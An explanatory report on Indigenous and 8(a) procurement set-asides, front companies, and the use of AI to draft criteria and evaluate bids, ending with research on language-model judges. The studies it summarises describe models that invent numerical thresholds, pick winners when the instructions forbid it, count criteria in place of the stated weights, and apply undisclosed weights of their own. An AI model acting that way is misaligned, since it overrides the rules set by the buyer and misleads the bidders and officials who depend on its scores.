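The departments explained this in different ways. The prison service said it had no process for checking, and that it usually hired individuals or community facilities, who could be assumed to do the work themselves. Shared Services Canada, which runs government computer systems, said the official guidance did not explicitly state the rule. The employment department believed the rule applied only when a bidder proposed to use subcontractors, and it monitored none of its sampled bidders because none had proposed this. Under that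 reading, a firm can avoid the check by not mentioning its subcontractors, and a pass-through already has a reason not to mention them. The Ombud rejected the department's interpretation, although the government's own purchasing manual mentioned the 33% rule only in connection with subcontracting.

Indigenous Services Canada told the Ombud that monitoring was mainly the departments' job, but the Ombud found no evidence that it had ever told the departments this. A department can request an audit after the award if it suspects a breach, but an officer who isn't monitoring the work has little reason to suspect one. The three departments requested no such audits in the two years under review.

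Losing bidders might have noticed a front, since they know which firms in their industry can do the work. But a firm that loses a set-aside can't take its complaint to the trade tribunal or the Ombud, because set-asides fall outside the trade agreements. It has to go to the Federal Court, which is slow and expensive. In eight of the 27 files, officials had wrongly told suppliers that the tribunal and the Ombud would hear their complaints.

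One contract was part of a pilot scheme in which officials rate suppliers every six months on quality, management, cost and schedule, but not on who performs the work. A front with a capable firm behind it could therefore earn excellent marks, which might help it win another contract.

### Counting contracts as if they were work

The 5% target has a related fault. If a department awards an Indigenous business a $10 million contract, the department counts the full $10 million towards the target, even if the business does a third of the work and subcontracts the rest to non-Indigenous firms. The 33% rule applies only to set-asides, so on other contracts a business could subcontract all the work and the contract would still count.

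The government reported that Indigenous businesses won $1.24 billion in contracts in 2023–24, or 6.1% of the eligible total. About 40% of that came through set-asides, according to Indigenous Services Canada's *Facts about federal Indigenous procurement policies and practices*. If every winner had done only the minimum the rules require, Indigenous businesses would have done about $164 million of the work, or 0.8% of the eligible total. They probably did much more, because many firms do their own work, but the government doesn't know how much. The reported figure can also be too low, because departments do not have to report what Indigenous subcontractors earn from non-Indigenous main contractors.

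The method gives departments a reason not to look closely, because exposing a front makes their results worse. The Ombud calculated that the prison service would have missed its 5% target in 2023–24 if it had left out the sampled suppliers that were not in the directory. The Ombud wants departments to count only work that Indigenous businesses have documented and been paid for. Indigenous Services Canada agreed that the method could be better, but said a change would take two to three years if it proved feasible.

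### Missing records in the directory

Indigenous Services Canada's *Audit of the Procurement Strategy for Indigenous Business* (2025) tested 50 firms chosen at random from the directory and found that verification documents were missing or incomplete for 68% of them.

The 68% of firms with gaps in their records may still have been eligible. The gaps were in records from 2020 to 2022, when an outside contractor did most of the checking, and the auditors found no evidence that it had collected or kept the necessary papers. Staff had also failed to move some records from old computer systems. A firm might therefore have sent all the right documents and someone else lost them, but the department could not show why it had accepted these firms. For a time, it had also let firms onto the directory before all their proof of Indigenous identity arrived, and staff had not gone back to most of those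 cases.

The department says past audits "have never found evidence of fraud", but it audits few of the listed firms each year. In August 2024 the directory had 2,925 active listings. The department did 213 general audits of listed firms in 2023–24, and at that rate auditing them all would take almost 14 years. It did two audits before contracts were awarded and one after. The Ombud's review doesn't make up for this, because it covered how departments behaved, not who did the work on each contract.

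Since October 2024 the department has been rechecking every firm on the directory and removing those that did not qualify or did not reply. This should make the ownership check more reliable, but it still won't show who does the work.

### The American 8(a) audit

The US government recently asked thousands of firms in its 8(a) programme for records that could show who did the work on their contracts. The programme, run by the Small Business Administration (SBA), gives small firms with socially and economically disadvantaged owners nine years of access to set-asides and to contracts without competition. In return, as Tribal Business News explains, the firms must do a set percentage of the work themselves.

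In late 2025 the SBA ordered all 4,300 firms in the programme to hand over three years of financial documents (SBA, 2026). These included bank statements, ledgers, payroll registers and subcontracts, according to Washington Technology's *SBA suspends 1,000 8(a) contractors for missing data submission deadline* (2026). An investigator who compared these documents could find a pass-through. For example, Marikina's bank statements should have shown refunds of its wage bill from another company.

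The SBA suspended 1,091 firms, about a quarter of the programme, for missing the final deadline of 19 January 2026. In March it began proceedings to expel 628 of them, which it said had "refused to comply". Its administrator, Kelly Loeffler, added that those with "something to hide" cannot do business with the federal government.

Many firms had other explanations. The law firm Ward & Berry reports in *What 8(a) Firms Need to Know About the SBA's Recent Suspension Notices* (2026) that the first notices went out two days after the deadline, and concludes that the SBA must have partly automated them. Some firms had already completed the programme, some had chosen to leave it, and some had trouble with the SBA's website. JD Supra's *SBA Issues Suspension Notices to 8(a) Firms Following Data Call* describes firms that sent complete answers one day late, before any notices had gone out, and were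 suspended anyway. The deadline had fallen on a federal holiday. Lawyers who want these firms as clients have an interest in presenting them as innocent, but the SBA itself withdrew several suspensions as unnecessary, according to the legal blog SmallGovCon.

A firm that is hiding something has a reason not to send its records, so silence is some evidence of fraud, though it may be weak. Nobody knows the real proportions, but suppose for illustration that 5% of the 4,300 firms (215) were fronts and that half of those failed to answer. The SBA would then have suspended about 108 fronts and 983 honest firms. The other 107 fronts would have sent their papers and kept their certificates until someone read the papers carefully.

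The SBA had stronger grounds against another 154 firms, all in the Washington area, which it moved to expel in February for exceeding the programme's limits on income or wealth. One of them had submitted financial statements in 2021 that showed it was over the limit, the SBA reported, but the agency did not act on them for more than four years. Exceeding the limits makes a firm ineligible, but its owner may still run the business and do the work.

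Auditors may now pay more attention to the work itself. On 21 October 2026 the SBA and the General Services Administration, which manages many federal contracts, announced an audit of contracts held by 689 of the suspended firms. According to *Sweeping 8(a) Audits Raise Enforcement Risks for Contractors* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the auditors will look for pass-throughs, among other things. This group does not include firms that answered on time, even if some of them are well-disguised fronts.

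### What the administration wanted

The administration has openly stated two aims. It wants to find fraud, and had some reason to suspect it because three contractors and a former official pleaded guilty in 2025 in a bribery scheme that involved 8(a) firms and $550 million in contracts. It also wants to end what it considers discrimination. In January Loeffler said the previous government had used the programme "to benefit favored minority groups" at the expense of other business owners, including white Americans. The SBA accepted 65 new firms in 2025, compared with more than 2,200 in the previous four years. In June 2026 it proposed a rule under which belonging to a racial minority would no longer by itself qualify an applicant as disadvantaged (Jamison, 2026, *SBA Proposes Rule Ending Race-Based Eligibility for 8(a) Contracting Program*).

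These aims conflict when an agency expels an honest firm, which shrinks the programme but is a failure if the goal is to catch fronts. The number of suspended firms is also a proxy, and an agency can raise it without finding a single front. The SBA's totals are therefore weak evidence of how much fraud the programme contained, though none of this proves that the agency acted in bad faith.

### ATI Government Solutions

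The best-known accusation concerns ATI Government Solutions, a technology contractor owned by the Susanville Indian Rancheria, a Native American tribe. ATI started in 2019 and became one of the fastest-growing small firms in federal contracting.

On 20 October 2025 James O'Keefe, a conservative activist, published a hidden-camera video in which he spoke in disguise to an ATI employee. She said that ATI did about 20% of the work on its contracts and subcontracted the rest. Washington Technology's *SBA probing 8(a) fraud allegations at tribal-owned contractor* noted that O'Keefe's organisations had a record of heavily edited videos.

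The next day the SBA suspended ATI and three of its executives from all federal contracting. Experts quoted in Federal News Network's *SBA sends another shot across 8(a) program bow* (2025) said the suspension was unusually fast and had probably left the company no time to respond. On 23 October the SBA also suspended ATI from the 8(a) programme. Both notices relied on the employee's statements and made the same allegations: that the tribe had given up control to the three executives, that ATI was a pass-through, that it routinely broke subcontracting limits, and that the tribe received a smaller share of the benefit than its share of ownership.

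If the allegations are true, ATI is a front of the kind that ownership checks miss. ATI denies the allegations. In its appeal against the 8(a) suspension, it argued that the woman was a former short-term employee who had no personal knowledge of its compliance with the rules and later retracted her statements. It also complained that the SBA had not asked it for any information before suspending it.

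#### The ruling of May 2026

The appeal went to Christopher Holleman, an administrative judge in the SBA's own appeals office. He ordered the agency to file every document it had relied on. The SBA filed only the letter that had suspended ATI from federal contracting in general. It left out the 8(a) suspension notice that ATI was appealing, and it supplied no video.

The SBA had also stopped defending the employee's statements. It now argued that ATI's general suspension was enough to justify the 8(a) suspension. But the general suspension rested on the same statements, so the new argument added no evidence about ATI.

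On 18 May, in the SBA Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of ATI Government Solutions* (2026), Holleman ruled that the SBA could not replace its original reason with one it had thought of later. He sent the case back and gave the agency until 12 June to file a complete record, including any videos it had used. He also reminded it that suspending a firm requires enough evidence for a reasonable belief that misconduct happened, roughly what the police need for an arrest. The SBA does not have to prove the misconduct, but it needs more than an uncorroborated accusation.

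Some reports of the decision overstated ATI's victory. SmallGovCon's *Back to the Drawing Board* said in its headline that the office had overturned the suspension, but Holleman left it in force. He also did not decide whether ATI was a pass-through, because the record contained too little for him to review the SBA's decision.

The appeals office does not appear to have published a later ruling. On 21 October 2026 the SBA extended the general suspension by six months, and the next day ATI sued the agency and Loeffler in federal court. *Solution Provider Accuses SBA, Administrator Kelly Loeffler, Of 'Brazen Abuse'* (Kovar, 2026) reports that ATI alleges the suspensions cost it hundreds of millions of dollars and that the SBA used it as a scapegoat to justify a broader attack on the 8(a) programme. The SBA also suspended six affiliated companies, four of which, according to ATI, had never bid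 for a contract. An extension of this kind requires a request from a prosecutor or similar official. ATI says no such official has contacted it, though a criminal investigation could be under way without its knowledge. The SBA told Kovar that it does not comment on active litigation.

### The cost of a wrong accusation

A year after the video, the public still can't tell whether ATI is a front. ATI's contracts, invoices and payroll could largely show how much of the work it did. The SBA's poor record may help ATI escape if it is a front, but if it isn't, a tribe has lost a major source of income because of an edited video.

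The law accepts weaker evidence for a suspension than for a permanent ban because a suspension is meant to be a short, protective step while officials investigate. But a small firm may not survive a suspension. Suspended 8(a) firms keep their existing contracts but can't receive new awards under the programme, and an appeal can take months. A general suspension like ATI's also stops agencies from renewing contracts. Customers may become wary too, because a suspension "brands the contractor as an imminent risk to the government", according to a lawyer quoted in PilieroMazza's *Matt Feinberg Comments on SBA's Sweeping 8(a) Suspensions*.

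Mistakes of this kind can also help the real fronts. In the invented tender, a set-aside for certified firms would have gone to B, the honest firm, at 10.8 million. Suppose the buyer first demands three years of records from both certified firms. B's owner has no accountant, struggles with the website and files a day late, so the buyer suspends B. C files on time because the established company behind it has staff who handle such paperwork every week. C is then the only eligible bidder and wins at 11.5 million.

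## Where does AI already evaluate bids, and who answers for its errors?

Officials who have no time to look up a supplier or read three years of bank statements may welcome software that does this for them. An AI system can draft the criteria for a tender, check documents against the rules, score the bids, or choose the winner. A badly drafted criterion affects every bidder, but they can all read it and object before the deadline. Scoring happens after the deadline, and a firm whose bid is scored wrongly may never find out how the score was reached.

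Most AI models now used in public procurement support planning before the tender. In an OECD survey cited in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), 54% of models did this, and 31% supported the tender itself.

### Drafting criteria in Switzerland

Swiss law requires public buyers to include ecological, social and economic sustainability in their tenders. Officials must turn that duty into criteria for furniture, food or building work. *Generating and Evaluating Sustainable Procurement Criteria for the Swiss Public Sector* (Gao, Matoshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes a first draft of these criteria. It sends a language model the official guidelines for the sector, detailed instructions and an expert's example. The model returns a table of criteria, each with the proof a supplier must provide and three levels of ambition. If the table has the wrong structure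 or lacks links to its sources, the program tries again, up to five times.

To test the program, two data scientists compared 50 generated criteria for furniture with 60 an expert had compiled. Only eight of the expert's criteria had no counterpart among the generated ones. But the generated criteria were on average less than a third as long, and they often left out the specific certificate the expert had named. One required only "transparent reporting on sustainability aspects", with a sustainability report as proof, which any firm with a competent writer could supply.

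The team also calculated an automatic "coverage" score, which divides the number of generated criteria by the number of expert ones. A table with enough irrelevant criteria would therefore get full marks, although a separate score for similarity of wording partly offsets this flaw. A second language model then marked each criterion from 1 to 5 on points such as relevance and completeness. Gao and colleagues conclude that such a model can screen drafts, but that experts still have to judge whether a criterion is enforceable.

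Finally, a procurement expert tried the software. Its tables were well organised, but it paraphrased official text, left out criteria and sometimes invented numerical thresholds. An invented threshold can decide a contract, as the choice between pass marks of 10 and 14 did for bids B and C. This was one expert's experience with models from 2024 and 2025, and current models might do better.

### Checking and scoring in Hefei

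In 2024, the public tender centre in the Chinese city of Hefei and the AI company iFLYTEK developed a language model that checks tender documents and helps to evaluate bids. *Across China* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a tender for lifts in which the system produced a full evaluation in 15 minutes, a task that would normally take five experts three and a half hours. The human panel then examined the findings and approved them unanimously.

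The published figures sound impressive but leave out what a buyer would need to know about errors:

| Reported since the start of 2025, or to date | Missing |
|---|---|
| The system flagged 3,264 questionable clauses in about 36,000 tender documents | How many flags were wrong, and how many bad clauses it missed |
| Experts unanimously adopted its results in 91.17% of 657 cases | How officials chose the cases, and what went wrong in the other 58 |
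| Its alerts helped to solve 324 collusion cases | How many alerts pointed at honest firms |

The 91% is also hard to interpret because experts who read the system's findings first may go along with them. Under the British procedure, by contrast, each evaluator marks the bids alone before hearing anyone else's opinion. Agreement between the system and experts who had not seen its report would be much stronger evidence.

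Detecting collusion seems a more promising use, because people can check the evidence. In a tender for sewer pipes, the system found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors in two supposedly independent bids. A comparison like this might expose a front company if the firm behind it also bid and the same people wrote both bids. It would find nothing if that firm did not bid.

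The system also checks for terms that unfairly exclude bidders. A set-aside excludes bidders too, but the law may require it, so a compliance checker has to distinguish mandatory exclusions from unfair ones. Xinhua gives no figures on how the system handles social goals.

In early 2026, eight Chinese government departments nevertheless issued a directive to spread such tools. By the end of 2026, some provinces and cities should be using AI to check documents, assist evaluation and look for collusion. The rest of the country has one more year to follow.

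### Albania's AI minister

In Hefei, people decide who wins the contract. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, seemed to propose a larger role for AI in September 2025, when he presented an "AI minister" called Diella and said it would oversee public procurement. Brojka describes this as political communication bordering on public relations. She understood that the state's IT agency would buy a different system for tenders.

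Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow some uses of AI, including drafting tender documents, supporting electronic auctions and monitoring contracts. According to Brojka, the amendments do not establish which institution would be liable if a system went wrong. She also warns that a model trained on past tenders could learn to favour firms that won through corruption.

In July 2026, ten months after the announcement, Rama said he expected the procurement system to be first tested in 2027 and possibly used from 2028 (Gazeta Tema, *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says*, 2026). Albania therefore had no results from an AI evaluator at that point.

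### Trax and the disputed weakness

The best-known legal dispute concerns support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The US Army chose Southwest Range Services at $449.4 million over Trax International at $420.0 million. The tender ranked technical ability first, then past performance, then small-firm participation, and together these counted for significantly more than price. Both companies got the top rating for small-firm participation, so this secondary objective did not distinguish them.

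Trax protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews complaints about federal awards. Among other things, it objected to a weakness that evaluators had found in its plan for taking over the existing staff. They had criticised Trax for proposing to mirror the range's organisational structure. Trax said its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section. The Army admitted it had "errantly assigned" the weakness.

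GAO denied the protest in May (*TRAX International Corporation*, 2026). A protester has to show that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. The official who made the award had listed the weakness but based his decision on Southwest Range's strengths, so GAO found that the mistake had not harmed Trax's chances.

That decision does not mention AI. AI became central to the dispute in late July, when Trax sued in the US Court of Federal Claims. Trax's complaint, quoted in Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, calls the weakness a "classic AI hallucination", meaning a plausible statement that an AI system made up. The Army told Trax that the official who made the award had not used AI. But according to the complaint, quoted in Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could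 increase transparency*, the Army "refused to say" whether the board that evaluated the proposals had. No ruling in the case appears to have been published by early December 2026.

The known error doesn't prove that the board used AI, since a tired human could also have taken a word from one section and applied it to another. Trax's argument about Southwest Range's strengths may be stronger. The official adopted those strengths from the board's report, and Trax says the record doesn't show whether a person or a tool identified them. If a tool produced a false weakness and nobody checked it, the tool could also have produced a false strength. The award depended on the strengths, so an error there would be much harder to dismiss as harmless.

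GAO never ruled on the merits of an earlier allegation of this kind. Salient CRGT, an IT company, lost a contract with a US defence security agency to a rival whose price was $78 million lower. It claimed that the agency had improperly relied on AI to evaluate the offers. The agency replied that "human evaluators" had assessed them, and Salient did not respond to this point. In *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), GAO dismissed the AI allegation as abandoned and denied the rest of the protest. The agency's reply does not settle whether AI helped the evaluators, because a person who reads an AI summary and agrees with it is still a human evaluator.

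Bidders also make errors when they use AI. *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, counts 12 protests to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that contained errors from generative AI, such as a reference to pages that did not exist. All 12 failed, for reasons including missed deadlines and weak arguments. A company answers for invented references in its protest because everyone can see who filed it. If AI invents a finding in an agency's evaluation, the error is harder to trace because a losing bidder usually can't see how evaluators produced the finding.

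### Rules on AI in evaluation

As of 27 October 2026, no US federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The General Services Administration had issued a policy on AI acquisition that month (K. Sophie Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026), but rules for buying AI don't determine how officials may use it to judge bids.

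The closest general rules are in an April 2025 memo on government AI from the White House budget office, OMB. The memo imposes extra duties on "high-impact" uses. As the National Law Review explains, a use is high-impact if the AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects the rights of a person or entity, or certain other interests. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them and provide human oversight. They had 365 days to document compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Covington (2025) adds that agencies must update their inventories of AI uses every year.

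Losing a large contract could count as a significant effect, so the high-impact classification may depend on whether the AI output was a "principal basis" for the award. An agency can say it wasn't, because officials made the final decision. David Timm, a procurement lawyer quoted by Washington Technology, has complained that few civilian agencies report bid evaluation as high-impact.

In one tender, US Special Operations Command told bidders that AI might summarise their proposals, check compliance and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks, but that government staff alone would make the final judgements. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* objects that strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for such an award. If officials adopt most of what the tool highlights, its output strongly influences the award even though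 a person signs the decision.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk, but does not appear to name bid evaluation as a high-risk use. Brojka suggests that a procurement tool might count as high-risk if it performed a task in the category of access to essential services, such as assessing creditworthiness. But that category mainly covers individuals, and most bidders are companies. The Act also exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare work that a human later reviews. A buyer could argue that the second exemption covers a tool that drafts scores for a panel.

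### The duty to give reasons

Public buyers have to justify an award whether or not they used AI. In the United States, GAO will question an evaluation that is unreasonable or undocumented. SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency's Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* describes a 2026 case in which a bidder successfully challenged the Defense Intelligence Agency. The duty to justify an award is weaker for some purchases, including orders under pre-negotiated agreements like the one Salient wanted.

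AI makes it easy to produce reasons that sound convincing but do not explain how evaluators reached a score. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who rely heavily on AI may be unable to say how they reached their findings, what instructions they gave the tool, or whether they checked its output. Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, thinks agencies will have to prove that a human "meaningfully reviewed" the output. Courts have not yet decided how much proof they will require.

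Special Operations Command's tool would make such proof difficult because, according to the tender, any generated report data "is not saved". An agency could still keep the evaluators' own notes, but nobody could compare them with the tool's report to find out what the evaluators had copied, corrected or overlooked.

Suppose only A and B bid in the invented tender, under South Africa's 80/20 split. B should win by 85.6 points to 84. An AI tool overlooks one of B's promises and suggests 10 social points instead of 12. The panel accepts the suggestion, and A wins by 84 to 83.6. The score sheet shows the correct split and addition. B's owner can see the 10 but can't tell whether an official found the promise unconvincing or the software missed it. With the tool's report, the owner could show that it left out the promise and that two more points would have won B the contract.

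American tenders like the one at White Sands are harder to check because they give the weights in words. When a tender describes one factor as "more important" than another, a court has no sum to recalculate, and only the written reasons can show that officials respected the order. Suppose a tool gives every bidder the top mark for small-firm participation because every proposal contains a well-written paragraph about it. The factor then has no effect on the result. If the tool's output has not been kept, a court can't tell whether the bidders were equally good or the tool failed to distinguish between them. Both companies in the Trax case also got the top mark, but there is no evidence that this happened there, and Trax did not challenge those marks.

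Running the tool again would not reliably recover the missing report. The same model can give different answers to the same request, and the supplier may have replaced it by the time a case reaches court. Gao and colleagues ran one of their models ten times and kept the most complete table, because that model tended to produce short tables. A buyer needs to save the instructions, the model version, the input text, the output and any changes officials made. These records would show that the buyer told the model to give the social goal 20 points out of 100, but they would not show that the model did so.

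## Do AI evaluators apply the weights and priorities they are given?

If only A and B bid in the invented tender under South Africa's 80/20 split, an AI evaluator could wrongly recommend A for either of two reasons. It might misread B's offer and score it too low on the social goal. Or it might score both bids correctly but give price more weight than the law does. More careful reading would fix only the first error.

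Researchers have studied both errors in language-model judges, which score texts or choose between them. The tests used material such as chatbot answers, medical cases and grant applications. None involved a procurement award, so any conclusion about tenders is an inference from other settings.

### Picking a winner when the rule forbids it

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a rule for combining marks. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, uses pairs of answers to simple arithmetic questions. In the main test, the researchers told the model which answer, if either, did better on each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. The model therefore didn't have to read the answers.

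The model was to choose an answer only if that answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the model had to reply that the rule did not determine a winner. The instructions explicitly barred it from inventing weights or priorities, or from counting which answer won on more criteria.

Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, took this test without step-by-step reasoning. They made no mistakes on the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner or the 289 exact ties. But on the 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they picked a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

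The researchers then swapped the order of the two answers and asked again, and many choices changed. The worst model, GLM-4-9B, chose the same position both times in 766 of the 1,345 pairs. Across all six models, there were 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, and in every case that answer had won more criteria. The models had used the majority count that the instructions prohibited. When the two answers won equal numbers of criteria, no model chose the same answer in both orders.

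An evaluator that counts how many criteria each bid wins, ignoring their weights, could cancel a legal preference. Suppose a tender gives the social goal 40 points and four other criteria 15 points each, and a bid earns either all the points for a criterion or none. Bid X wins the social goal and one other criterion, for 55 points. Bid Y wins the remaining three, for 45 points, and the evaluator would choose it because it wins more criteria.

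Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three open-weight models with reasoning switched on judged every possible combination of results on the five criteria, and broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. The 81% figure therefore greatly overstates the risk for a buyer with a modern reasoning model. But these models were given the correct marks, which an evaluator reading real bids would not have.

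When models had to read the answers themselves, the results depended on the model and on whether the instructions included an explicit rule. With the rule, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never picked an answer the rule forbade in 400 conflicts (200 pairs, each shown in both orders). Two smaller models did so 31 and 84 times. These models returned only a verdict, so it isn't clear whether they misread the answers or misapplied the rule.

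The researchers also ran a version that listed the criteria but not how to trade them off. GPT-6.1 Sol then picked a winner in 176 of the 400 conflicts. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all conflicts), it did not state the assumption behind its choice. The two versions also required different answer formats, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Real tenders often leave the trade-off open in this way, ranking the factors in words or giving a range of weights. Pan and colleagues propose that a rule supports a winner only if that option wins under every weighting the rule allows. Suppose a buyer announces that price will count for 80 to 90 points and the social goal for the rest. C wins the invented tender at 80 and A wins at 90, so the announced rule doesn't determine a winner. An evaluator that names a winner has supplied a weight of its own. A human panel would also have to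 supply a weight, but a court could ask its members why they chose it.

### Stated weights and applied weights

A legal weight sets how much of one goal is worth giving up for a gain in another. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on such a weight when they are given one. It used doctors' descriptions of patients who may or may not need emergency care. Sending everyone to hospital wastes resources, and sending too few people misses emergencies.

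The researchers asked a model how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, they told the model how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary visit, and asked what the patient should do. If a missed emergency is r times worse, the model should send the patient to hospital whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + r). This threshold is about 9% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and about 91% at 1 to 10. The researchers could work out which ratio a model had applied by finding the threshold that best fitted its decisions across 1,248 versions of the cases.

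The experiment covered seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, on six models at three levels of reasoning each. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range when they used reasoning, and GPT-5.4 did so even with very little reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the instruction when reasoning was off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios.

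An evaluator that responds too weakly to the weights it is given would give a social goal less weight than the law requires. In the invented tender, a model that was told to use an 80/20 split but behaved as if it were 85/15 would choose A instead of C. Its report could still state the 80/20 split, so readers would not see the difference.

A buyer could adapt the method to test an evaluator before using it. Under the 80/20 formula with a lowest bid of 10 million, eight extra social points are worth 1 million, so B, with 12 social points, should beat A, with 4, at any price below 11 million. The buyer could give the evaluator both sets of marks and raise B's price until the evaluator switched to A. If it switched at 10.5 million, it would be giving the social goal only half its legal value.

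When nobody stated a ratio, the models still applied one, which ranged from a moderate to a strong emphasis on safety depending on the model and the level of reasoning. Yamin and colleagues conclude that a model's default is itself a value judgment that users cannot see in advance.

A list of criteria still leaves the model to judge how much each one matters. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) asked 21 models to compare pairs of chatbot answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and detail, then estimated how much each quality influenced each model's overall choices. The estimated weights were stable for any one model but differed considerably between models. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave following instructions more weight than correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. A buyer that switched models could therefore change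 the priorities applied, even if it kept the same instructions.

Cao and colleagues also tried steering four models by naming the six qualities that mattered most for the target choices. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, then made better overall choices, but its estimated weights moved further from the target. Better results on a set of test bids would therefore not prove that an evaluator had adopted the legal weights.

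*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured how models balance conflicting goals, such as efficiency and equality, when the instructions don't say which matters more. Newer models generally made more coherent choices, but a coherent preference can still differ from the legislature's. Models that favoured equality in this test also leaned more towards the US Democratic Party in two separate evaluations of political bias. In the *EconEvals* procurement task, the model only has to find the best items it can buy within a budget, with no competing bids or legal preference to consider.

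#### Asking models to supply the weights

A buyer might go further and ask a group of models to represent different interests and agree on the weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tried this for running a clinic. Three copies of a small Qwen model played the intake staff, doctor and scheduler, and each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

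At first, each copy gave its own concern more relative weight than the others did in all 12 combinations of role and clinic conditions. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this clearly held in only 3 combinations and had reversed in 6. When the copies also exchanged arguments, one clear difference remained. A fixed formula that moved all the scores towards the average kept all 12 differences, because it narrows the gaps without changing the order. If a buyer assigned one AI agent to speak for local trainees, discussion with the other agents might therefore remove the concern it was supposed to represent.

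In a second experiment, two somewhat larger Qwen models chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department, with each pair shown in both orders. Depending on the model and role, they picked the same plan both times for only 19% to 61% of the pairs. The smaller model sometimes chose a plan that was worse on both waiting time and opening hours, but only when the better plan came second. These models ran with reasoning switched off, and stronger ones may do better. Still, a statute already sets the weights, so a public buyer has little reason to use a model to choose them.

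### Marking the criteria

Evaluators sometimes reach a wrong result by applying the rule correctly to wrong marks. Pan and colleagues also tested four reasoning models on 23 pairs of real chatbot answers. They selected pairs in which helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted, and four human raters agreed completely about which answer did better on each criterion. The rule again prohibited choosing a winner. The models chose one in 36% to 86% of their valid responses, but every choice followed correctly from the model's own marks, which differed from the human ones.

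People also differ in their marks. In the same collection of ratings, Pan and colleagues applied the rule to each rater's own marks, and the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average marks of the other three raters, the result contradicted the rater's choice in 28.8%. This calculation involved no AI, so an AI evaluator's disagreement with one official is weak evidence that the evaluator is wrong.

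The closest setting to a tender is probably grant assessment, in which experts mark long proposals against published criteria. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, gave 2,267 British research proposals to six open-weight models. They compared the models' rankings with the experts' by correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best model, averaged over ten runs, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with those of the panel members who assessed the shortlist.

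Individual reviewers also agreed only weakly with each other, with a correlation of 0.24. The model's correlation with them was not much lower, at 0.19. The gap was much larger for panel members, who had a correlation of 0.38 with each other and 0.14 with the model. The models saw only two sections of each proposal, and confidentiality rules limited the researchers to models that could run on an isolated computer. Larger models with the full documents might do better.

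#### When the marks are too close together

The models in the grant study gave higher marks than the reviewers, and their marks were mostly much closer together. In one funding round, scores on a six-point scale had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.82 for the reviewers and 0.29 for the best model. These differences don't affect rankings, which were what interested Thelwall and colleagues, but they matter a great deal when the marks are combined with price in a weighted sum.

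Suppose an evaluator compresses the social marks in the invented tender to a similar degree, moving each one 65% of the way towards 12. The 80/20 formula then gives these totals:

| Bid | Price points | Original social points | Total | Compressed social points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 84 | 9.2 | 89.2 |
| B | 73.6 | 12 | 85.6 | 12 | 85.6 |
| C | 68 | 20 | 88 | 14.8 | 82.8 |

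The evaluator still ranks the bids in the same order on the social goal, and the addition is correct, but the final order reverses. The social goal is nominally worth 20 points, but it now separates the bids by only 5.6 points instead of 16. By luck, the bid that loses first place here is the front company's, but an honest bid with 20 points would have lost in the same way.

A buyer could correct for this by rescaling the marks over a wider range, but it would have to set and publish the conversion formula in advance. If the rescaling depended on the bids received, a new bid could change everyone else's social score, much as bid D changed the price points.

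#### Agreement on important criteria

A wrong mark changes the total score more when the criterion has a heavy weight. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared the marks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave to reports written by three AI research tools. Experts had written 931 pass/fail criteria for 65 questions and given each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The two models agreed on 74.2% of judgments for criteria of weight 1, 80.9% for weight 2 and 80.8% for weight 3. They agreed somewhat more often on the more important criteria, but still disagreed on about one in five of those judgments.

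On average over all 65 questions, both models ranked the three tools in the same order. But they agreed on the best tool for only 57% of individual questions, compared with 33% expected from guessing. A tender is more like a single question than an average of 65, because the buyer has to choose one winner from one set of bids.

In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini passed a report that Claude failed. A lenient model does less harm if it marks every bid, so a buyer should use the same model for all of them. The models disagreed in 27.9% of judgments on criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. Deciding whether a training plan is credible would presumably call for the same kind of analysis.

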